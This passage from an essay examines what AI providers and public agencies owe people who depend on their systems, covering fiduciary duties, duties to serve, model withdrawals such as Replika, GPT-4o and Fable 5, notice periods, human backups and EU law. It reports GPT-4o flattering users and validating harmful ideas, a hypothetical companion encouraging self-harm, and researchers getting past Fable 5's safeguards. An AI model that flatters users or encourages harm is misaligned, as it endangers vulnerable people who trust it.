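| The deployer imposes it (the claimant) | Yes, for the office and the provider | Yes, mainly for the office | Yes, for the office, which told her to apply this way | Yes, if either can change the system unchecked |
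| It arises by drift (the caseworker) | Yes, for her managers and the supplier | Only partly, since nobody planned it | Weakly, if the supplier promoted the summaries | Yes, if managers set quotas at will |
| The user brings it about against warnings (the translator) | A minimum, for the provider | No, she did it herself | No, if the warnings were sincere | Little, if she can move to another service |

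The lonely man has the easiest case. Even a voluntarist can hold the provider responsible, because it chose to encourage his attachment and profited from it. The claimant also has several independent grounds for her claim, and the county would have to rebut all of them to show that it owes her nothing.

Goodin's principle matters most in the caseworker's case. The supplier, her colleagues and her managers all contributed to her dependence on the summaries, perhaps without foreseeing it. If special duties required a promise, an invitation or a culpable decision, there might be nobody responsible for making it possible for her to work without them. Goodin's principle instead assigns responsibility to those who can now help. Her managers can lower the quota, and the supplier can give notice before it removes the summaries.

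The translator's case depends on whether the provider meant its warnings. A "do not rely on this service" notice means little if the provider also emails her every morning to suggest new work she could hand over. Her dependence would then belong partly in the first row. The provider would also owe her more if it had hidden a cheap way to save her glossaries. Kittay's ground doesn't separate the four cases, because it mainly concerns what society owes the people in all of them. It could still justify public help for the translator after the provider has done everything it owes her.

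### Whether dependent people owe anything in return

The county might say that claimants have obligations too. The system pays most of them in two days instead of four weeks, so perhaps they should put up with the occasional misread payslip, or let the provider train its next model on their files.

H. L. A. Hart gave the classic argument for an obligation of this kind in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people accept limits on their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit from their restraint must accept similar limits. Suppose a tenants' association runs an AI adviser, and each member is supposed to check ten of its answers a month. A member who asks for advice every week but never checks an answer takes advantage of those who do, even if he never promised to help. Rawls adopted a version of this principle of fair play in *A Theory of Justice*,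 but required that the arrangement be just and that the person have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people could use such a principle to force unwanted favours on others. In his example, a person's 364 neighbours set up a public address system and give each resident a day to play records and tell stories. By the time his turn comes, after 138 days, the person has sometimes enjoyed listening at his window, but Nozick thinks he doesn't have to give up a day.

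Simmons saves part of the principle by distinguishing people who accept a benefit from those who merely receive it. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it or take it willingly and knowingly. In one of his examples, Jones refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then sneaks out at night to take the water, so he has accepted the benefit and owes them something. The man at the window has merely received the broadcasts, unless he thinks they are worth the price and is glad to take them on those terms.

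The claimant logs on of her own accord, which may make her look more like Jones, but she does so to get housing support that is already hers by right, and the AI system is the only way to reach it. The provider is a supplier that the county pays, not a fellow member of a joint enterprise who has made sacrifices for her. She may well owe taxpayers and other claimants something, such as an honest account of her income, but she would owe the same if a caseworker read her payslips.

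A defender of fair play can reply that some goods are so important that people must contribute to them even if they never accepted them. George Klosko argues this about goods such as national defence, which nobody can do without. Housing support might qualify, but faster processing by AI doesn't, because claimants received the same support from the counter. Even if claimants did owe a fair share, that would not by itself entitle the provider to collect it by training a model on their files.

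Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) suggests that someone who provides an unchosen benefit can also owe something to the recipient. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island but cannot speak to them first. He drops gold cubes, each worth $5 million, from a plane, and one breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still wronged him and may owe him an apology and compensation.

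She contrasts this with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save his life. The rescuer may do so without consent because he prevents a greater harm. The rich man injures someone who was not in danger, only to make that person better off. A critic can object that the line between preventing harm and providing a benefit is often unclear, as it is with the benefits system. If delays at the counter were getting people evicted, the office was like the rescuer when it introduced a faster system that might misread some payslips. If everyone was already getting paid before the rent was due, and the system only saved them some waiting, the office was more like the rich man.

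Even a rescuer who breaks someone's arm while saving them should set it afterwards if he can. Suppose an AI system pays a benefits claimant early for eleven months, then wrongly cancels her twelfth payment, and she can't pay her rent. The benefits office can't treat the eleven early payments as making up for the missed rent, because she was entitled to all twelve payments.

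## Working out who owes what when a system is changed or withdrawn

A provider can accept that it owes something to the people who depend on its system and still not know what to do when it retires a model. The law has detailed rules for some older relationships. Someone who undertakes to exercise discretion over another person's interests has a fiduciary duty to act for those interests. Trustees, lawyers and company directors all have this duty. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance, for example, may not lend the money to her own business, even at a good rate of interest.

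Benjamin Lange, in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), argues that a company can become a fiduciary of the people who use its AI assistant. He starts with three features of long-term use. The company has continuing discretion over things central to a user's welfare, such as her mental health, judgement and time. She is vulnerable to its choices because she cannot inspect the training data or find out what the next update will do. Her reliance also grows over months as she tells the assistant about her life and sets it up to suit her.

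These features do not by themselves make someone a fiduciary. An employer, for example, has discretion over an employee's central interests but is not her fiduciary. A fiduciary must also have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in the other person's interests, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking. Lange argues that an AI company gives this undertaking through design, by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive, constant and concerned for the user, which invites her to rely on the company's judgement. A clause in the terms of service disclaiming this undertaking does not cancel it.

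Even a voluntarist could accept duties that arise this way, but the undertaking is the easiest part of the argument to attack. A waiter can be attentive and concerned without promising to put the diner's interests before the restaurant's. Lange answers by looking at what the system is for, how much personal disclosure it invites and how long the company means people to use it. A companion app clearly qualifies, and he thinks a general-purpose assistant does too once someone has used it for months with her own instructions and history. He also holds that a company either is or is not a fiduciary, but all three of his indicators come in degrees, so many ordinary assistants are borderline cases.

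### What the four duties require

A company that qualifies owes its users loyalty, care, candour and good faith, and each duty is stricter for a companion app than for a productivity tool.

Loyalty forbids the company to put its own interests ahead of the user's. Suppose the makers of a companion app find that the message "I missed you" brings people back every evening. If they keep it for that reason even though it is bad for users, Lange would say they have breached loyalty. The breach can occur before anyone is harmed, just as a trustee does wrong by investing a child's money in her own venture even if the venture succeeds. A fiduciary must eliminate such a conflict if she can. Otherwise she must neutralise it, which for an AI company could mean separating the staff responsible for retention from those who decide how the assistant treats people, and letting outsiders review the training.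 If she can do neither, she must stop the activity. Lange thinks neutralising the conflict is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, while a company may train its model directly on what keeps people engaged.

Care requires informed judgement, so a company has a duty to find out whether its system is harming users. A man reading one conversation at a time may not notice that he has drifted away from his friends over six months, but the company could see the pattern across thousands of users. According to Lange, a company that could look for such harm but doesn't is in breach of this duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. The drawback is that the company must watch its users more closely, and Lange leaves open how far privacy should limit this.

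Candour covers what the company tells people at the start and whenever it makes a change that matters to them. The assistant shouldn't express commitments that the company won't keep. Before a significant update, the company should give users notice, reasons they can understand, access to their history and enough time to leave.

Good faith concerns the company's grounds for a change. Lange imagines a developer that decides people would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. The developer expects to lose engagement, which satisfies loyalty, and it announces the change with its reasons, which satisfies candour. But some users had set the assistant up to work differently, and they never authorised the developer to decide what is good for them. Lange thinks they have a complaint even if the developer is right. The developer should let them choose a setting where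 possible, and otherwise justify the change more fully. Changes required by law or needed to prevent abuse are exempt, if that is the real reason for them.

Good faith and loyalty can conflict. Suppose people have grown fond of an assistant that flatters them because the company trained it for engagement. Loyalty requires the company to correct this, yet good faith seems to protect the assistant they signed up for. A sensible reading is that a fiduciary can't use people's attachment as a reason to continue something it should never have built, but still owes them a warning and time to adjust. Someone also has to decide whether the flattery was harmful or merely pleasant, and Lange would let independent reviewers check the company's judgement.

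### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" for the data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that this would solve few of the problems with online platforms. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes their charge that it would solve even those only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", by undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both. For example, if a companion app earns more when people stay longer, its directors seem to fail either the shareholders by limiting use or the users by not limiting it.

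Part of this conflict disappears if a statute imposes the duty, because directors have to obey the law while they pursue profits. For example, asset managers with their own shareholders already owe fiduciary duties to clients. But companies would still have an incentive to breach the duty, and a breach would be harder for users to notice than missing money is for clients. The objection is therefore strongest against a duty that companies adopt voluntarily and nobody else enforces.

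Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, also fear that the idea makes people complacent about platforms' power and leads them to give up on stronger regulation. Lange tries to avoid this by limiting his account to assistants that people use over long periods and by offering it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. He admits that companies might claim to comply while leaving the underlying conflict unresolved. His theory also wouldn't prevent a legislature from passing a fiduciary bill and considering the matter closed.

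### People who never signed up

Lange says his argument addresses voluntary use and does not resolve what happens in institutional settings, so it offers the housing claimant little support. The provider made its commitment to the county, not to her, and she uses the system because of her rent, however friendly it sounds on the phone.

The older law on businesses that serve the public fits her case better. Under English common law, innkeepers and common carriers (businesses that offered to carry goods or passengers for the public) generally had to serve anyone who would pay, if they had room. American courts and legislatures placed similar duties on railways and on gas, electricity and telephone companies. These duties applied because the company had offered the public an essential service, often with no practical alternative, even if the customer had no relationship of trust with it.

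The duty to serve also limits how a company may leave. Under the US Communications Act of 1934, a telephone carrier needs the federal regulator's permission to end interstate service to a community, and the regulator must consider whether the public would suffer. Congress had imposed a similar requirement on railways in 1920. Such a rule for the benefits system would require the provider to ask a regulator before withdrawing, and the regulator would ask how the county would then pay 40,000 people.

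Utilities usually got something in exchange for a duty to serve, such as an exclusive territory, the right to run pipes across other people's land, or prices set to cover their costs. An AI company typically gets none of these. The law also limits how far such a duty can go. In *Brooks-Scanlon Co. v. Railroad Commission of Louisiana* (1920), the US Supreme Court held that the state could not make a lumber company keep running its railway at a loss, even if its timber business was profitable. A strict duty to serve could also discourage providers from bidding for public work. The duty seems most justified where a public body makes people use one provider's system, since that body can write the duty into the contract and pay for it. People who can choose among three chatbots need much less protection.

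The county owes claimants their housing support by law whether or not the provider leaves, and paying a company to read the payslips does not transfer that duty. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits, because a person who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she appeals. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court did not require a prior hearing for disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government.

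Both cases concern decisions about individuals, so a court might not use them to stop a county from changing its software. The three considerations are still a good guide to what the county owes when it makes a change. The claimant could lose her home, a new model's error rate is unknown, and testing the model on old claims is cheap. The county should therefore test each version before it decides real claims, and be able to pay people if the provider disappears. Lange's view is that duties follow control, so the provider has to announce and explain the change, since only the provider knows it is coming, and the office has to keep the payments going.

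### Cultivating a relationship while keeping the power to rewrite it

Lange's earlier paper, *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (March 2026), examines a wrong that may occur before a company changes anything. The power in the title is the company's ability to act from outside the relationship to change how an AI companion behaves, without the user being able to hold the company answerable within it. If a woman tells a friend that she is depressed and the friend turns cold, she can ask the friend why. If a company makes her AI companion turn cold overnight, asking the companion achieves nothing because it did not make the decision.

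He argues that the commitment and trust people expect in personal relationships presuppose three conditions. Each party's contribution is their own, no outsider can rewrite how either behaves, and no outsider can replace either of them while the relationship supposedly continues. A relationship with a companion app meets none of these conditions. Parents who employ a nanny have less power than this over her relationship with their child. They can tell her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they want a different temperament, they have to hire someone else.

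Lange objects to designing a product so that people expect commitment while keeping the power to take it away. The power alone isn't wrong, since a novelist has it over characters whom readers love. His argument relies partly on Scanlon's account of invited reliance. He adds that it is wrong to build an environment that regularly invites expectations it can't support, even if the company compensates everyone and never releases a harmful update. He considers this a weighty reason against such designs, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

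A company could answer that its users know they are talking to a product. Lange replies that the design is meant to keep that knowledge from governing how they respond. A companion that remembers a man's divorce and asks how he is coping invites him to expect continued concern, even if he knows it is software. This argument seems right for a new user, but it is less convincing for someone who has seen the companion's personality change three times and has good reason to expect a fourth change.

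A company that can rewrite an AI companion can also repair it. A lonely man whose companion started encouraging him to starve himself would be much worse off if nobody could change it. Lange would let companies keep this power, but he wants them either to stop encouraging expectations they won't meet or to accept outside limits on how they use it, such as independent review of updates, notice with a period in which people can opt out, and help with moving to another service. He accepts that these measures only partly replace being able to confront a friend.

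His argument also applies, less strongly, to general-purpose assistants if the company can foresee that people will treat them as companions and does nothing about it. It does not apply to the benefits system, because claimants are never invited to treat it as a friend.

### What happened in five cases

These cases differ in who made the change and in how much people depended on the system.

| System | Date | People affected | Notice | Remedy |
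|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, sexual role-play removed | February 2023 | About 2 million users, 250,000 of them paying | None | Restored in March for people who had joined before February |
| GPT-4o, replaced in ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | Many of about 700 million weekly users | None | Returned within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o, retired from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 0.1% of users were choosing it each day | 15 days | Newer models |
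| Second Sight's retinal implants | 2019–2020 | More than 350 people | Many got none | No lasting support from the company |
| Claude Fable 5, suspended | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | All its users, number unpublished | None | Other Claude models, then restored access |
| OpenAI models in Cursor | Planned for 12 November 2026 | About 5% of Cursor's model traffic | 76 days | Three workarounds, then a new agreement |

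When Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika, users described their companions as "cold" and "a different person". Lange cites research by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that the share of posts about mental health in the user community rose about fivefold after the update. This shows that a change to a product can distress people much as a loss would. It doesn't show how many people were harmed, because upset people post more and a post is not a diagnosis.

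Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka that month to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children among other things. Protecting children is a legitimate ground for changing a companion, so good faith could permit such an update. Candour would still have required Luka to tell adults beforehand. Luka later gave existing users back what it had removed, but on Lange's view this could not repair the relationship, because it was another product decision that the company could reverse.

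OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Some people had built work routines on GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to it. After they protested, OpenAI brought it back for subscribers, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice of the final retirement, explaining that most people had moved to newer models and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. But free users could no longer choose it, so that figure doesn't measure how many of them missed it, and even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

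Software developers got much more time. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), the remaining versions of GPT-4o will run until 14 January 2027 in OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Developers need time to rewrite and test their code, but people who confide in a model also need time, and OpenAI had known since August that some of them were attached to this one.

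A longer notice period might have harmed some GPT-4o users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made the model flatter users and validate harmful ideas, and families later sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicides. If OpenAI had retired the model because it was dangerous, fifteen days' notice could have been too long. But OpenAI gave a different reason, so danger can't justify the short notice.

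Second Sight's Argus II implant gave some blind people a crude form of artificial vision, using electrodes on the retina and a camera in a pair of glasses. It was not an AI system, but patients were unusually dependent on it because part of the device was inside their eye. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that Second Sight stopped making the implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly ran out of money, though existing implants kept working until something broke.

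It is hard to think of a company with a clearer duty of care than Second Sight, but a company without money or staff can do little to fulfil its duties. Patients needed spare parts, repair instructions and somebody their doctors could ask about scans. Second Sight could have arranged much of this fairly cheaply while it was still solvent.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, one of them Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and did not affect its other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. It restored Fable 5 about 18 days later.

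Anthropic had released the model only on 9 June, so few people could have come to depend on it, and they could use an older Claude model on the evening of the suspension. The case better illustrates how suddenly a system can be withdrawn. An American customer lost access because of an order about foreigners. A provider able to check nationality could have avoided this, although such checks would have intruded on customers' privacy.

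The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the suspension protected people from very little. The restored model also differed from the original because a new filter blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model and tells users when this happens, which is roughly what candour requires. In its announcement, Anthropic thanks users for their patience but does not mention compensation.

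In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The developers who used Cursor had done nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that they would be most affected and gave the longest notice its contract allowed.

Most Cursor users could easily replace OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists three options: paying OpenAI directly and connecting the account to Cursor, installing OpenAI's own coding extension, or switching to another company's model. The direct connection would not have restored autocomplete or background agents, so teams that relied on those features had more to lose. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)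 reports that OpenAI let the November deadline pass and then agreed with SpaceX to continue. A team that spent October moving to another model did so unnecessarily, but it would have been in a far worse position if the cutoff had come without warning.

### Notice periods and stored models

Providers have made some commitments to give business customers notice before withdrawing a model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's usual notice for generally available models in its API at six months. Anthropic's stated minimum for its publicly released models is 60 days. Whether either is long enough depends on how quickly the deployer can test a replacement. A benefits office that needs three months to check a new model against old claims would have enough time with OpenAI's usual notice but not with Anthropic's minimum.

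Providers also differ in how they handle requests for a withdrawn model. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 in its API, software that still requests it will get an error. Google has instead redirected requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones since 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin. An error would stop the county's payments, but it would be more obvious than a replacement that started rejecting different people. The office would do best to choose the replacement itself and test it before the shutdown date. It should also check the price, since OpenAI's recommended successor to GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text.

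In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to reverse a withdrawal that turns out to be a mistake. OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 only because it still had the model. But users can't use stored weights unless somebody pays to run them. Restoring the weights also may not bring back a companion, which depends on saved memories, instructions and filters as well. And the promise may end if Anthropic does, whereas Second Sight's patients most needed such a promise when that company was failing.

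### When a dangerous system has to be withdrawn

The duties conflict most sharply when a provider has to withdraw an unsafe system that people depend on. Suppose an update makes the benefits system wrongly reject 200 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each month. If the office switches it off, its two caseworkers can decide about 600 claims a month by hand, and about 1,400 people will have to wait. Leaving the system on would hurt fewer people, but some of them could lose their homes over a mistake that the office knew about.

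If the system rejects 400 claims a month in total, a better option than either is for caseworkers to check every rejection before it takes effect, while the system goes on approving the other 1,600. This works only if the system's approvals are reliable and someone can do the checking. If the fault exposed claimants' bank details to thieves, the office would have to switch the system off at once. It could then repeat last month's payment to existing claimants and keep the caseworkers free for new ones.

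The example suggests an order in which to meet the duties:

1. Stop the serious harm with the narrowest measure that will do it.
2. Warn people as early as the danger allows, and give them the real reason.
3. Keep the essential service going by other means while they move.
4. Support those who cannot make the move alone.
5. Compensate people for the losses that remain.

These duties are listed in the order they should be met, but all of them are required. Danger can justify shortening the warning and the transition, or skipping them. People then have less time to protect themselves, so they will need more support and will probably have larger losses to recover. A provider that must act overnight therefore owes more afterwards than one that could give six months' notice.

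The Fable 5 suspension shows that a provider should prepare narrow measures in advance, because it won't have time to build them after an order arrives. In an emergency, a provider may be unable to warn people before the system stops, but it can tell them that evening what has stopped, what still works and when it will next report. If the details would help attackers, it can withhold them for a time without inventing another reason.

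Cursor's customers had a fairly easy transition because other models were already available in the same tool. Claimants have no such choice, so the office has to arrange the transition for them. It must protect their rent before the phone line and the two-day decisions.

Support mattered most in the Replika case. Volunteer moderators of a user forum posted suicide-prevention resources after the update, although Luka had more reason to foresee the distress and more money to deal with it. A provider that has to withdraw a companion because it encourages self-harm should warn users in plain words rather than through a staged farewell from the companion, let them keep their conversations where this is safe, and put those who seem at risk in touch with a person. It should arrange this human help before the withdrawal if it can do so within hours, but it shouldn't keep the companion running for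 weeks to do so.

Compensation depends on who caused the loss and who could have avoided it. A refund may be enough for a Fable 5 subscriber who used an older model for 18 days. If a claimant is charged a late fee because the office had no way to pay her, the office should reimburse her, and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. When a government orders a withdrawal to protect the public and nobody was at fault, there is a good case for compensating people with public money, because a few people have borne losses to make everyone else safer. Second Sight's patients could expect little from a company that had nearly run out of money. A provider whose failure would leave people in that position should set aside money for compensation before it runs short.

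## Choosing mechanisms that let people refuse, replace and object

The benefits claimant cannot refuse the AI system, the county could not replace it quickly, and nobody may notice if it keeps misreading payslips from people with several jobs. These problems need different remedies. Having a caseworker decide her claim by hand would give her an alternative to the system, but it would not alert anyone to the misread payslips. Before paying for a mechanism, a reviewer should know which problem it is meant to fix and how to tell if the mechanism stops working.

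### A person who can decide instead

A human alternative makes consent more voluntary, because the claimant can refuse the AI system and still get her rent money, and it lets her withdraw later. Most opt-outs do neither of these things. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) considers the two usual ways to avoid data collection, turning off a setting or giving up the service, to be false choices. For example, someone can turn off location tracking on a social network, but her taxi app will still track her.

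At the benefits office, a claimant who asked for a caseworker would have her claim decided from the original documents. If the caseworker only reads the system's summary and approves its recommendation, her claim still depends on the system. A reviewer can check for this by giving caseworkers some payslips that the system is known to misread. Caseworkers who make the same mistakes probably aren't reading the documents.

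In the earlier example, one extra caseworker would cost the county $6,000 a month. Once the office has hired her, the main danger is neglect. Few people use the alternative to the AI system, so managers give its staff other work, the queue grows and even fewer people choose it. The advice line closed in much the same way, although there rising fees drove people out. A budget that doesn't shrink with the number of users would help. The warning sign is a growing difference in waiting times. If the AI system takes two days and a caseworker takes six weeks, the office is penalising people who refuse the system.

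### The right to an offline life

In June 2023, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to its constitution, extending the existing protection of people's bodies and minds to their digital lives. The text in International IDEA's *Rights in the digital age* (2025) includes "the right to an offline life". According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, this guarantees that state services can never become entirely digital. Geneva already had a directive to offer public services both online and offline, but a constitutional right is harder to repeal. Judges will have to decide how far the new right extends.

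Neuchâtel followed in November 2024, when 91.51% of voters backed a right to digital integrity on a turnout of 28.74% (The Swiss Times, *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity*, 2024). Supporters there also wanted people to keep access to a human contact in the administration (The Swiss Times, *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity*).

Zurich voters rejected an initiative that demanded a right to live offline, a right not to be judged by a machine, and several data rights. The canton's government, the Regierungsrat, objected in *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2024) that it would have to maintain parallel infrastructure in almost every area, from public transport tickets to university enrolment. It expected considerable extra costs but said it could not reliably estimate them.

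The cantonal parliament proposed a milder version, set out in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025). It would have let people use state services by non-digital means unless a law made an exception, and would normally have required a human to make any decision that restricted fundamental rights. The party GLP Kanton Zürich supported this version in *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), arguing that a modern administration can put digital services first but may not exclude anyone. Voters rejected the initiative by 74.61% and the milder version by 55.63%, according to University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025).

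The result doesn't show that most people in Zurich want to lose their counters, because both proposals combined offline access with other rights and the government said it would keep several channels open anyway. But the near-unanimous support in Geneva and Neuchâtel was not repeated in Zurich, where the government had warned about the expense.

An offline right would also solve only part of the claimant's problem. If she posted a paper form, a clerk could scan it into the same AI system. A caseworker on a video call would be a human alternative, even though the call is online. And as the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich pointed out, a cantonal right can bind only public authorities, so it would not help someone who depends on a bank or a companion app.

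### What EU law gives people

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to some decisions that a machine makes alone. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would include refusing housing support. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else.

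The exceptions to Article 22 are broad, though. A machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A government could use the last exception to automate its benefits office. Under the first two exceptions, people can ask for human intervention and contest the decision, but this gives them a review after the machine has decided, not another way to apply. Article 22 also doesn't cover decisions that a caseworker really makes with help from an AI summary. The European Commission proposed loosening the article in November 2025, so a reviewer should check the wording in force.

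Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits are high-risk. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee these systems and must tell people when a system is used to make or assist decisions about them. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision. But the act gives nobody a right to avoid the system, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027.

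### A backup that can carry the load

A human alternative staffed for the few people who ask for it may be far too small to serve everyone if the AI system fails. For example, a hypothetical office receives 10,000 cases a day and relies on an AI system to decide most of them. Without the system, its staff can decide 1,000 a day. During a five-day outage, 50,000 cases arrive and staff decide 5,000, leaving a backlog of 45,000 cases when the system returns.

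Suppose the restored service can handle 11,000 cases a day. Since 10,000 new ones still arrive every day, it reduces the backlog by only 1,000 a day and takes 45 days to clear it. In general, if *a* cases arrive each day, staff alone can decide *h*, the outage lasts *d* days and the restored service can handle *c*, then:

backlog = *d* × (*a* − *h*)

days to clear it = backlog / (*c* − *a*)

| Staff capacity in the outage | Capacity after the outage | Cases waiting after five days | Days to clear them |
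|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 45,000 | 45 |
| 2,000 | 11,000 | 40,000 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 9 |

Doubling staff capacity reduces the backlog to 40,000 and recovery to 40 days if capacity stays at 11,000 once the system returns. That is a small improvement for twice the staff. If the extra staff keep deciding cases after that, capacity rises to 12,000 and recovery takes 20 days. Spare capacity in the system could shorten recovery even more, as the last row shows, but it doesn't help during the outage.

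Each person's wait can differ from the recovery time because it depends on which cases the office takes first. If it takes the oldest first, nobody waits more than about four and a half days, though people who apply weeks after the outage still face some delay. If it takes the newest first, some people could wait about seven weeks.

A backup that exists only on paper is hard to spot from these totals. Suppose the emergency plan assumes staff can make 1,000 decisions a day, but they are out of practice and manage only 200. The backlog is then 49,000 instead of 45,000, which hardly looks like a failure. But if 800 of each day's cases are urgent, 3,000 urgent cases would be waiting by the end of the outage, whereas at the planned rate staff would have decided every urgent case the same day.

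Staff may well be less able to work without the AI system than the plan assumes. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research in which auditors who had mainly worked with support software were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study it cites, finance professionals reported knowing less about how to work without AI as they relied on it more. The colonoscopy studies had more mixed results, so an office should run the drill described earlier and use the measured figure in its plan. Staff should also practise identifying urgent cases without the system, so that they can still put those cases first.

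### Whether the majority pays for a few

Keeping caseworkers can look unfair to people who don't want them. If 39,900 claimants are happy with the benefits system and 100 would prefer a person, the county could spend the caseworker money on something that helps everyone. The Zurich government raised a version of this objection when it complained about parallel infrastructure.

The 39,900 would also need caseworkers if the provider went bankrupt or an update went wrong. At 300 claims each a month, seven caseworkers could decide all of the county's 2,000 monthly claims. The county would need to hire five more, which would cost $30,000 a month, or 75 cents per claimant. When the system is working, the caseworkers could serve people who prefer a person and give auditors human decisions to compare with the system's. The county could also bargain harder with a provider it could manage without.

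This reply works only if the alternative can expand in an emergency. A part-time clerk with a stack of paper forms might satisfy the 100 people but would do little for the rest. The reply also fails where hiring enough staff would be too expensive. A bank that screens fifty million payments a day can't do it by hand, so it would need a second automated system as its backup.

Some claimants shouldn't have to show that giving them a caseworker would benefit anyone else. The county requires the 1,000 people with several jobs to use a system that often misreads their payslips, so it owes them a correct decision, even if the majority gains nothing from the caseworker who makes it.

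### Moving to another provider

The county would depend less on its provider if it could move to another one quickly. The EU's Data Act has regulated switching between cloud services since September 2025. A provider may require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within another 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running in the meantime and let the customer take its data. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

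These rules probably cover many AI systems that providers run online, although some of the rules don't apply to services built mainly for one customer. A customer that switches providers can take its data but not the model. A county could therefore move its claim records to a competitor whose system makes different mistakes. If testing the new system takes three months, the county should use its right to extend the transition. It should also ask whose model the competitor uses, because two benefits products may run on the same one, and switching between them wouldn't protect the county if that model were withdrawn.

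The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. These firms must identify alternatives, test their plans sufficiently and review them periodically. Their contracts must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service.

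A benefits office could put similar terms in its own contract, but it would have to pay for staff time and for running two systems during tests. A plan can still fail if the named substitute has no spare capacity or every other customer intends to move to the same company. A reviewer can ask when the office last ran real claims through the substitute, and whether the substitute has reserved capacity for the office.

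### What escrow can save

Software escrow is useful when a supplier disappears. A third party holds a copy of the software and releases it to the customer after an agreed event, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. If the software is an ordinary accounting program, the customer can hire programmers to maintain it. For an AI system, the copy needs to include the model's weights, the code that runs them, the instructions and filters around the model, and the tests.

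The customer also needs enough computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory would require at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting 16 such chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $35,000 a month.

A county could probably afford that in an emergency, but a national service might need thousands of chips for its traffic. If a large provider failed, all its customers would be looking for chips at once. Training a replacement model could take far more computing power than running the old one. Escrow can therefore keep a service running for a while without giving the customer a realistic way to develop it, and an old payslip reader becomes less useful when the benefit rules change.

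Providers also have good reasons to refuse escrow, because the weights of a leading model are valuable and thieves could misuse them. Escrow is most useful for small, specialised models that the customer could run itself. A county that relies on a leading general model would often do better to test a model whose weights anyone can download and reserve the computing power to run it. The best evidence that escrow works is a test in which someone other than the provider starts the system from the deposited copy.

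### Finding a pattern in complaints

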